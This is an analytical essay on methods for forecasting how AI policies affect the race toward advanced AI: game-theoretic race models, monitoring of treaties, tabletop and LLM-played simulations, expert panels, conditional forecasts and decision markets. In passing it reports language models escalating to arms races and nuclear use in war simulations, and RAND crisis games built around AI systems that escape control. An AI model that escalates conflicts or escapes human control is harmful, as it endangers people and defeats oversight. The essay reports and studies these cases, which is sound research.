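Teams in an evolutionary model copy the choices that have earned other teams more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to AI races in *To regulate or not*. According to *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), teams in the model choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions, and the outcomes fall into three regions, only one of which needs regulation.

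A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two teams compete for a prize of 100 and share it if both take precautions. Skipping precautions gets the AI built sooner, which raises the prize to 150. A team that skips them beats a team that takes them, and if both skip them, they share the prize. But a team that skips them may lose everything.

| Chance that an unsafe team loses everything | Each team's average payoff if both are safe | Each team's average payoff if both are unsafe | What teams end up choosing |
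|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | Safe, if enough teams start out safe |

A fine of 80 for skipping precautions would make safety the better choice in every row. At a 60 percent risk, the fine would raise each team's payoff from 30 to 50. At 20 percent, it would lower the payoff from 60 to 50, because the teams were better off taking the risk.

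*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports the same pattern in the full model. Penalising all unsafe behaviour helps where regulation is needed but suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low. Penalising unsafe behaviour only by teams that had voluntarily committed to safety avoids most of that harm, which is useful to a regulator who doesn't know how large the risk is. But the payoffs include only the teams' own gains and losses. If an AI disaster would mostly hurt other people, a fine could be worthwhile even at a 20 percent risk.

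Limits on compute can also have opposite effects on risk in different markets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per company always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe in some markets and lower it in others. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that companies with few competitors may spend extra resources on safety as well as capability. In such a market, a cap on compute could delay AGI, as the growth models predict, but make it more dangerous when it came.

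### Companies that offset a rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a racing company will accept it. The required cut in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over time, is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. Under a rule that slows all three equally, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent, because no company falls behind the others and the industry as a whole counts all of the risk, while a company deciding alone counts only a third of it.

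If one of three companies nearly stops capability research, its rivals cut the share of compute they spend on it only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three nearly stop, the probability falls to 6 percent.

Companies in the model also undo part of any gain in safety by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if no company changed speed, but only to 66 percent once they speed up. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

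Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about safety research. Two companies can each advance at any speed up to 1, while safety advances at speed g, and there is a risk of disaster only while the best model is ahead of safety. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever models are ahead of safety, there are three cases:

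| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | The companies race |
| λ between the two limits | They may race or keep pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They can keep pace with safety, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If better safety research raises g to 0.9, the limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2. The same hazard is then above both, which rules out permanent racing.

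The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model there is a completely safe pace, and faster safety research lets companies grow faster without exceeding it. In Gan's model there is always some danger, and better safety research reduces how much of it a delay can remove. Real companies would probably behave more like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they could agree on what counts as a safe pace, which they can't yet do reliably.

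The middle case is hard to forecast because the same companies with the same incentives may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. A law might then change the outcome just by changing those expectations, even with weak penalties, and forecasters couldn't tell from the companies' incentives whether it had succeeded.

Disclosure between rival companies looks more useful when they can respond to one another's choices and are trying to hold one another to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer gap between building a model and releasing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to enforce an agreement.

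*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much monitoring an agreement between two countries would need. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from an open race, while one that cheats undetected gets 3.2. If monitors catch a cheater in time with probability q, the race resumes, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5, which means q ≥ 32%

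This threshold is low, but it gets harder to meet as the pause goes on. Compute keeps growing, so a follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. That leaves monitors less time to detect cheating, and after about 19 months adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, still well short of the five-year US-China pause that the AI Futures Project proposes.

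### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Most of these models take a policy as given and are used to derive the response. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the best policy when the regulator can't predict the response. In their model, one company scales up a technology that it can't later scale back. The company and the regulator learn about the technology's dangers as it is scaled up and as time passes, but the company may learn more, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more from success.

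Their main result is that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case outcome. This limit caps how far the company may scale the technology in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and lets the company go more slowly without penalty. For example, it might allow 10 units this year and 20 next year if no harm has appeared by then.

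In the worst case, the company knows no more than the regulator, and no policy can improve on the regulator's own choice. If the company does know more and stops at 6 units, the regulator benefits from the company's caution, because the company is less careful than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that offers the same guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

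The result is a strong argument for caps that change with the evidence, at least for a single company that obeys them. The model leaves out competitors, so it can't show whether a cap in one country would push development into another.

### What the equations can support

Race models are most useful for showing the direction of a policy's effect and the conditions it depends on. They show, for instance, that disclosure is more dangerous when small leads decide a race, and that a fine can be harmful when the risk is low. These conclusions follow from the models' assumptions, so a forecaster can ask whether those assumptions fit the case. Where models give different results, as on safety research, a forecaster at least learns which fact to look for.

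These models are poor guides to the size of an effect because their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, so the strength of the race is assumed. A common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if racing carries a 75 percent risk, but by 21 points if racing carries a 25 percent risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the probability of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its most advanced AI. It rises to 79 percent if the follower's development also stays dangerous until it finishes.

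The models can't provide dates either. Gan takes the race's 18-month length from the AI Futures Project, and *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include calendar time. A forecaster who needs a date has to combine the direction of the response in these models with a growth model or a projection of chip supply.

### People playing the roles

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and can invent their own moves, whereas a mathematical model includes only the moves its author thought of. In Intelligence Rising, the best-documented exercise on AI races, teams play states and leading AI developers over several rounds. They decide what to research, what to build and whom to deal with, and facilitators decide the outcomes.

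Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and other facilitators reported in 2024 on 43 games held over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

In RAND's games about AI crises, players act as senior American officials who have to advise on an emergency that has already begun, such as one in which AI systems have escaped control. These games can reveal that officials lack a plan or a legal power they would need, but not how likely the emergency is, because the designers made it part of the scenario.

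Suppose that 30 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had ended in a treaty (the 30 is invented). If the games were independent, the sampling error would be about 14 percentage points either way, but playing more games would only give a more precise estimate of how often the game ends in a treaty. The designers choose the starting position and the players, and the players know that nobody will lose an election or a company. Facilitators also decide whether a secret project succeeds or an inspection finds it, so their beliefs about AI partly determine how often treaties survive. If several groups of players independently find the same way around a rule, a forecaster should take that loophole seriously, but can't assume that real companies would use it as often.

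Organisers could learn more about a policy by running the same scenario with and without it and assigning players to the two versions at random. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share of games that end in a treaty, they would have to run each version about 90 times. That makes about 180 games, more than four times as many as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising reported running over four years.

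### Language models playing the roles

Language models could play many games in an afternoon, so researchers have begun to use them as players. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight countries in a simulated world. All five models they tested escalated conflicts at times, sometimes into arms races and in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of language models with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The choices broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models were sometimes more aggressive. When the models simulated discussions among the players, the players agreed with one another too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious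 fault in a tool for studying how different leaders would respond. Today's models are far more capable and may do better, but finding out would require a new comparison with people.

Small details of a simulation can also make a policy appear to have an effect. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) had small language models play the buyers and sellers of hotel rooms. They tested a rule that barred sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and another that barred them from forcing extras into the basic price. Across three model sizes, the rules appeared to raise buyers' and sellers' total gain by 87, 35 and 29 points.

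But sellers under the rules had also used a different offer format, and their buyers had chosen in a different way. When Zhu and Chang made these the same in both versions, the effects became +7, −14 and +24. They then ran the cases of the four buyers the rules had seemed to help most three more times each. Those buyers' average gain fell from 229 points to 38, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

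The sellers did not reliably follow their own interests either. Those told to press harder for profit made 34 points on average, compared with 58 for sellers with the standard instructions. That test covered only three buyers, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a model told to play a self-interested government may not act like one.

Zhu and Chang also replaced the language models with sellers that followed fixed programs. The same two rules lowered the total gain by 24.5 points when sellers maximised profit, and raised it by 18.7 when sellers forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth. A simulated AI treaty could likewise look helpful or harmful depending on how the simulated governments behave. Researchers would have to check that behaviour against real governments, or at least against experienced officials playing the same game.

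## Asking experts and skilled forecasters conditional questions

Researchers can ask people to estimate a policy's effect instead of having them act out the response to it. They ask a panel the same question twice, once supposing that a government adopts the policy and once supposing that it doesn't, and compare the answers. Panel members can draw on anything they know, including political factors that no growth model includes. But two members can interpret the same question differently, and researchers can't tell this from the estimates alone.

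### How a panel works

The organisers choose a few policies and write a pair of questions for each, identical except for the policy. Panel members make private estimates, read and discuss one another's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. The organisers then combine the final answers, usually by taking the mean or median.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report on a workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a common version of this procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. After some training in probabilities, they entered forecasts privately in an app. They then saw the others' answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on who had developed 35 earlier American technologies, discussed the forecasts and data, and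 gave their final forecasts. The private first round keeps an early or senior speaker from swaying everyone else. Unlike the older Delphi method, IDEA doesn't require the panel to reach a consensus.

Panels mix forecasters with experts because forecasters rarely know the subject deeply and experts rarely have much practice estimating probabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. The method also uses a second, simulated panel of language models.

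### The 2023 workshop on AI policies

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists to compare policies. The institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecasts. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Aldred warns against treating the results as authoritative.

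| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Outcome | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | AI agents repeatedly improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model | 67% | 90% |
| API restrictions and model export controls | 5% | The same | 60% | 90% |
| Limits on compute | 15% | More than ten developers at the forefront in 2030 | 68% | 51% |

The API restrictions would stop language models from calling themselves through the API. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release a downloadable model above a stated capability level.

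Aldred concludes that raising the chance of API restrictions could have a large impact for anyone worried about self-improving agents. The participants' own numbers weaken that conclusion. In five of the seven percentage points where API restrictions pass, export controls pass too. If x is the risk when API restrictions pass alone, then

0.07 × 67% = 0.05 × 60% + 0.02 × x, so x ≈ 85%

API restrictions alone would therefore be associated with a fall of about 5 points, from 90 to 85 percent, rather than the 23 points in the table. Rounding could move this figure by 10 points or more, and the same people may not have answered both questions. Still, the calculation shows an easily missed kind of confounding, in which someone who imagines a world with one AI law tends to imagine others too, and attributes their combined effect to the first.

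Participants reasoned that limits on compute would stop the top developers from pulling ahead, so more developers would stay near the front. That could intensify the race, but the group that discussed it thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm.

### Whether the answers fit together

If a forecaster's two conditional answers are sound, weighting them by the chance of each branch gives the forecaster's unconditional answer. For API restrictions,

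0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% ≈ 88%

A participant who gave these numbers and an overall chance of 80 percent would have made a mistake, because 80 percent would require API restrictions to have a 43 percent chance of passing ((90 − 80) / (90 − 67) ≈ 0.43).

The workshop's forecasts on compute look odd by this test. They imply a 54 percent chance of more than ten developers at the forefront in 2030. But when participants were asked how many developers would be at the forefront of transformative AI, their median answer was four and the upper quartile was seven, which seems to leave less than a 25 percent chance of more than ten. The two questions may have concerned different dates, but a policymaker would get a very different picture of the industry depending on which answer they saw.

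Organisers have to check each person separately, because medians can fail the test even when everyone on the panel passes it. Here is an invented panel of three:

| | Chance of the policy | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 90% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Second member | 50% | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Third member | 10% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Median | 50% | 30% | 70% | 60% |

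Each member's overall risk is exactly right, but the medians in the first three columns imply an overall risk of 50 percent, not 60.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind on a survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and asked people with inconsistent answers to revise them. The group forecasts changed little. The researchers also used a stricter test, which compares a person's uncertainty in one case with their overall uncertainty. Suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance and thinks GDP growth would then have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Rapid progress alone contributes at least 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 to the variance of the economist's overall forecast. If the overall standard deviation is only 1.5 points, the variance is 2.25, and no forecast for the other cases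 can make the answers consistent. Between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' forecasts failed this test, depending on the question, though some failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

A panel can pass these checks without having estimated a policy's effect. In the earlier treaty example, the misleading conditional answers of 33.4 and 19.2 percent pass because their weighted average, 0.185 × 33.4% + 0.815 × 19.2%, matches the overall risk of 21.8 percent. The causal answers of 15.5 and 25 percent fail because the same weights give 23.2 percent. An organiser who applies the check to causal questions will therefore ask the people who understood the question to change their answers.

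### Safeguards against biological attacks

One way to reduce confounding is to fix how dangerous AI is before asking about the policy. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In a memo on the study, the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that develops forecasting methods, gives the median expert's answers:

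| Supposed situation | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers keep the most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against users who try to bypass their restrictions, and companies that sell synthetic DNA must screen their customers and orders. Based on these medians, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase caused by the AI capability (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

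AI capability is the same in the last two rows, so a respondent can't take the safeguards as a sign that AI has become more dangerous. This removes the most obvious confounder, but a respondent might still imagine that a failed attack had prompted the screening law, or that a government able to pass it would also be good at containing outbreaks.

The comparison with 0.3 percent is less reliable. Screening DNA orders would also stop attackers who don't use AI, so some of the fall may be in the risk that already existed. To estimate how much AI-related risk remains, the researchers would need a forecast for a world with the screening law but without the AI capability.

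A conditional forecast can also stay useful when forecasters are wrong about when the condition will be met. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Anyone who trusts the conditional forecast can raise their risk estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 percent without convening a new panel, unless the early success suggests that the test was easier than the experts had assumed.

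### How much uncertainty the answers carry

Participants in the workshop on the US government's role were asked to suppose that an American developer builds an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035. They then estimated the chance that the government would lead the project, meaning that it would decide when training starts and stops and would acquire the finished model. The average estimate was 34 percent (28 percent among the forecasters and 40 percent among the policy experts), with a 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent.

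That interval is an average of the participants' own intervals. Each participant gave the range in which they thought an ideal forecaster with all available information would put the probability, so the width reflects how unsure a typical participant was. Three hours of discussion barely changed the forecasts. The historical data couldn't settle the question, because the government had led 23 percent of past AI developments but 78 percent of the very expensive projects, and participants had to decide which was the better comparison.

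The participants forecast which governance regime would exist, not what effects it would have. An analyst who used the 34 percent as the weight in a coherence check would have to accept that it could be 11 or 61 percent.

When forecasters estimate a policy's effect, wide intervals can be less of a problem than they appear. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some disaster without a law at between 5 and 50 percent. They may be fairly sure that the law would cut the risk by a fifth, whatever its true level, because most of what makes the risk high or low is the same with or without the law. If organisers ask only for an interval with the law and another without it, the two will overlap almost completely, and the law will appear to have no effect. They should ask for the size of the cut and an interval around that.

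### Choosing questions by the value of information

A panel has time for only a few questions, so the organisers need to know which are worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find the events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events at least 10 percent likely that would change it considerably. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome. The researchers wrote 75 precise questions from the interviews.

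Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each and later about 20 minutes on each of a shortlist. The researchers scored the answers by their value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether an event happened. Let U be extinction and c the event. If learning the answer moves the probability of U from p to q, the size of the change is

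D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average change over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

A question that would settle U completely has the maximum score, −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). Dividing a question's score by this maximum expresses it as a percentage of the maximum.

One superforecaster's answers show how this works. The event was that by 2030 AI systems prevent large numbers of people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting certain homes or jobs. This person gave it a 0.5 percent chance, and put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent overall but 10 percent if the event happened. The event therefore accounts for 0.005 × 10% = 0.05 percentage points, or half the total risk, and if it doesn't happen the risk falls to about 0.05 percent. The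 two changes have sizes of 0.367 and 0.00015, so

VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020

The maximum for a forecaster who starts at 0.1 percent is 0.0079, so the question scores 25 percent of the maximum. A question about an unlikely event can be very informative if much of the danger comes from scenarios in which that event happens.

The other seven superforecasters thought the same event was much more likely, but on average they did not change their estimate of extinction. The group's mean was a 13-fold increase because one person had raised their estimate a hundredfold. A median would have shown almost no effect, and neither figure describes the panel well.

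Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions, because the researchers picked them largely for high scores from the same superforecasters in a quick first round, but chose the platform questions for popularity. Leaving out the one extreme rating would also lower the interview questions' average by about a third. Among questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The superforecasters were also predicting how they would change their minds, which McCaslin and colleagues can't check until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

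One of the platform questions was about restrictions on compute, and it scored only 0.13 percent of the maximum value of information. It could have scored this low even if the superforecasters thought restrictions would greatly reduce the danger. If the adoption of restrictions is also a sign of danger, the two effects can roughly cancel, so that news of the adoption barely changes the forecast.

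The method may be more useful for finding which events to hold fixed in a policy question. No panel can cover every combination of ten possible confounders. McCaslin and colleagues had seven superforecasters work through all 16 combinations of four high-scoring events, which is laborious but feasible. A researcher could choose the few events with the highest scores, drop any that wouldn't also make the policy more or less likely, and ask about the policy under each combination of the rest.

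However, answers about such small probabilities aren't very stable. Two superforecasters raised their estimates of the chance of extinction about fourfold between the main survey and the one on combinations, at least seven months later. That was enough to lift the group's average from 0.25 to 0.94 percent.

### Surveys about the pace of AI and about policies

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also from the institute, covers the survey from May and June 2026, which asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid.

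These forecasts are conditional on the pace of progress, not on a policy, so the difference between them is not an estimate of the benefit of a law that slows AI down. Most respondents may imagine that progress is slow because the technology turns out to be hard, in which case no developer anywhere has a dangerous model. If a treaty held progress back while chips kept accumulating, a government that broke the treaty could advance very quickly. The risks after 2030 could therefore be quite different in the two cases, even if AI were equally capable that year.

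The same wave included a question that would make a good condition for a policy forecast. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. With even odds, respondents can readily imagine both branches, and neither requires a political earthquake. The panel could ask for the capabilities of the best models in 2032 in each case. (The American order against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, and did not count because the models were already public.)

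Karger and colleagues asked respondents to estimate how each of six policies would change US economic growth and labour force participation. Two of the six act directly on AI development. One is a federal "Manhattan Project" that would spend 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure, and the other is a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI. The median economist expected the project to add 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in 2030, depending on the pace of AI progress, and the tax to have no effect.

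Respondents answered once for the world as they expected it to be and once assuming rapid AI progress. The answers that assume rapid progress are hard to interpret for these two policies, because the project is meant to make rapid progress more likely and the tax might make it less likely. Assuming rapid progress removes that part of the effect. The answers without that assumption are a better guide to what the policies would do, although respondents did not directly estimate in either case how much the policies would speed up or slow down AI itself.

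### Wording a question about causes

Participants in the 2023 workshop clearly thought an AI disaster would make restrictions more likely. They gave the United States a 30 percent chance of restricting compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 50 percent, the probability that one had happened would be 75 percent in a world with restrictions and 44 percent in a world without them. A question about the effects of restrictions, if read literally, is therefore confounded in the same way as the treaty forecasts.

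But people don't always answer literally. When the same participants considered how limits on compute would change the number of leading developers, they reasoned causally, explaining what the limits would do. McCaslin and colleagues saw the opposite when they asked superforecasters about a world in which nobody has built an aligned general AI by 2070. On average, the superforecasters lowered their estimates of extinction risk, perhaps because they took the condition as evidence that nobody had built general AI at all. If three members of a six-person panel reason causally and the other three treat the condition as evidence, the median doesn't estimate either quantity. Written reasons can reveal this split, so organisers should read them before combining the forecasts.

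A conditional forecast should sometimes be read literally, as what forecasters would believe if they learned that the condition was true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would double their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a future trial found that language models gave people a fivefold boost in laboratory skills. The trial wouldn't cause outbreaks, so its result is relevant only as evidence of the risk.

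A question about a policy has to be worded so that respondents don't treat its adoption as evidence about the events that led to it. Karger and colleagues told respondents to set aside the political and other conditions under which a policy might pass. This instruction is clear about what to ignore, but respondents still have to choose which conditions to imagine instead.

Organisers can make the question more exact by stating that a coin toss decides whether the law takes effect. An incident is then equally likely in both cases, so a perfect forecaster would give the causal answers. But a law nobody wanted would be hard to enforce and easy to repeal, so respondents may conclude that it would do very little. That is true of a law made by coin toss but not of the law the organisers have in mind. They therefore also have to state how long the law lasts, what money and staff its enforcers have,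 and whether other countries join.

A tied vote is more believable. The question might read: "On March 1, 2027, the Senate is one vote short of a decision on this bill, and the result depends on whether a senator's flight lands on time. Everything before that day is the same whether the bill passes or fails." The comparison is still fair because the flight has nothing to do with AI. The bill also has as much political support as a real one.

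This version measures something slightly different, because close votes happen mainly when people are already worried. If four fifths of tied votes on the treaty came after an incident, the treaty would cut the risk in worlds with a tied vote from 50 to 33 percent. That is a fall of 17 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the coin toss. A legislator who expects to cast the deciding vote needs the tied-vote estimate, while a researcher deciding years ahead which treaties to study may prefer the coin-toss estimate.

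Even experienced organisers get wording wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report *Introducing LEAP* after publication because of an error involving a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements. Organisers can test a causal wording before they rely on it by asking about a policy that can't plausibly have any effect, such as a resolution in which Congress expresses concern about AI. Lawmakers would be more likely to pass the resolution after an incident, so forecasters who treat its passage as evidence will report a higher risk with it than without it, while those who consider only its effects will report the same risk in both cases. Organisers can randomly assign the tied-vote wording to half the panel and the ordinary wording to the other half to see whether the tied-vote wording closes this gap.

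## Conditional prediction markets and decision markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on what happens, so carelessness costs them money, whereas a panel member who answers carelessly usually loses nothing. If a contract pays $1 when an event occurs and nothing when it doesn't, a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of about 30 percent. Anyone who thinks the chance is 40 percent can expect to profit by buying, and enough buying pushes the price up.

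### Contracts that depend on a policy

To compare a world with a treaty and a world without one, an exchange offers two contracts. The treaty contract pays $1 if governments sign the treaty and a runaway acceleration follows. If they don't sign, the exchange cancels all trades in that contract and returns the money. The no-treaty contract works the same way in reverse. Suppose a trader thinks governments will sign with probability t and pays x for the treaty contract. The trader breaks even when

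x = t × P(runaway | treaty) + (1 − t) × x, so x = P(runaway | treaty)

The chance of a treaty drops out, because traders get their money back whenever it fails.

In a decision market, an organisation opens one conditional market for each option, compares the prices, and adopts the option with the best forecast. A company's board could use one to compare the company's expected share price with and without the current chief executive. The economist Robin Hanson calls the use of decision markets in government "futarchy". His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* traces the idea of choosing policies by conditional market prices to an article from 1999.

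### What the prices measure

In the treaty example, traders who reasoned perfectly would price the two contracts at 33 and 19 cents. These prices measure the association between the treaty and the outcome rather than the treaty's effect, so they would mislead a government just as the conditional forecasts did.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this objection in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. One example is a real market that paid only in internet points. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the prices of related markets implied 5.4 percent if it didn't. The no-fly zone itself might well lead to a launch, but declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might take other dangerous steps. The prices can't separate these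 two explanations.

Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if officials promised to follow the prices, which would make their private motives irrelevant. Suppose an agency will adopt a rule only if the market's estimate of its chance of success ends above 25 percent. The price is 30 cents, and a trader believes it should be 20. If the trader is right, the price will probably fall below 25 cents before the close, and the exchange will cancel the bet. If the trader is wrong, the bet stands and loses. Sceptics therefore have little reason to bet, and the price stays too high.

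### The test with two coins

In 2025 Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into real markets. Coin A landed heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B was a trick coin that always landed the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it always landed heads. Each coin had its own market, where a contract paid $1 if that coin landed heads. Twenty-four hours before trading closed, Bailey would reveal which way coin B always landed. He would then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the market for the other.

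Before the reveal, A is the better choice by one percentage point. Yet B traded at $0.90.

The traders had good reason to pay that much. If B always lands heads, its price will rise after the reveal, Bailey will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price should collapse and the buyer should get a refund. Let p be the chance that Bailey cancels B's market if B always lands tails. A buyer who pays x breaks even when

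x = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × p × x, so x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41p)

The contract is worth 59 cents if there is no chance of a refund and $1 if a refund is certain. A price of 90 cents implies that p is about 84 percent, so traders were fairly confident that a bad coin would lose. The formula assumes that a good coin always wins. In Hanson's version, a mistake is equally likely for either kind of coin, and a price of 90 cents implies a mistake about 14 percent of the time, which is nearly the same answer.

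Anyone who treated the pre-reveal prices as forecasts for a flip made that day would have chosen the worse coin. It was worse by only one percentage point, but the prices implied that it was 30 points better.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that the prices were biased and that acting on them would have been a mistake. But he argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, information then arrives, and someone uses that information to decide. He listed this problem as "decision selection bias" in a 2002 talk on conditional markets.

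Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. A simplified version with invented numbers needs only two equally likely situations:

| | Share price if the board keeps the chief executive | Share price if it dismisses the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $120 | $80 |
| Situation 2 | $50 | $100 |
| Average | $85 | $90 |

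Traders don't know which situation the company is in, and given what they know, dismissing the chief executive is better by $5. But the board does know, and it will keep the chief executive in situation 1 and dismiss them in situation 2. The conditional prices are therefore $120 for keeping and $100 for dismissing, which makes keeping the chief executive look better.

Hanson proposes several remedies. People with access to the decision-maker's information should be free to trade, so that prices reflect what they know. The organisation should announce the decision shortly before making it, so that traders don't worry that it will depend on later news. It should also measure prices over a short, known period, and pay traders more for information just before that period begins.

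These remedies work well in the treaty example. Suppose everyone knows by the day of the vote whether an incident has happened. After an incident, the treaty contract will trade at 40 cents and the no-treaty contract at 60 cents. Without one, they will trade at 5 and 10 cents. The treaty contract is cheaper either way, so comparing the prices identifies the better choice.

Dynomight conceded that prices in Bailey's test did reflect causes by the close, but replied that a small change would keep them biased until the end. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the markets close at once. On a 2, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. On any other number, nothing happens. The markets are as likely to close before the reveal as after it, so p is one half and B is worth 74 cents. If the markets close first, B wins with a price of 74 cents to A's 60, even though A is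 the better coin.

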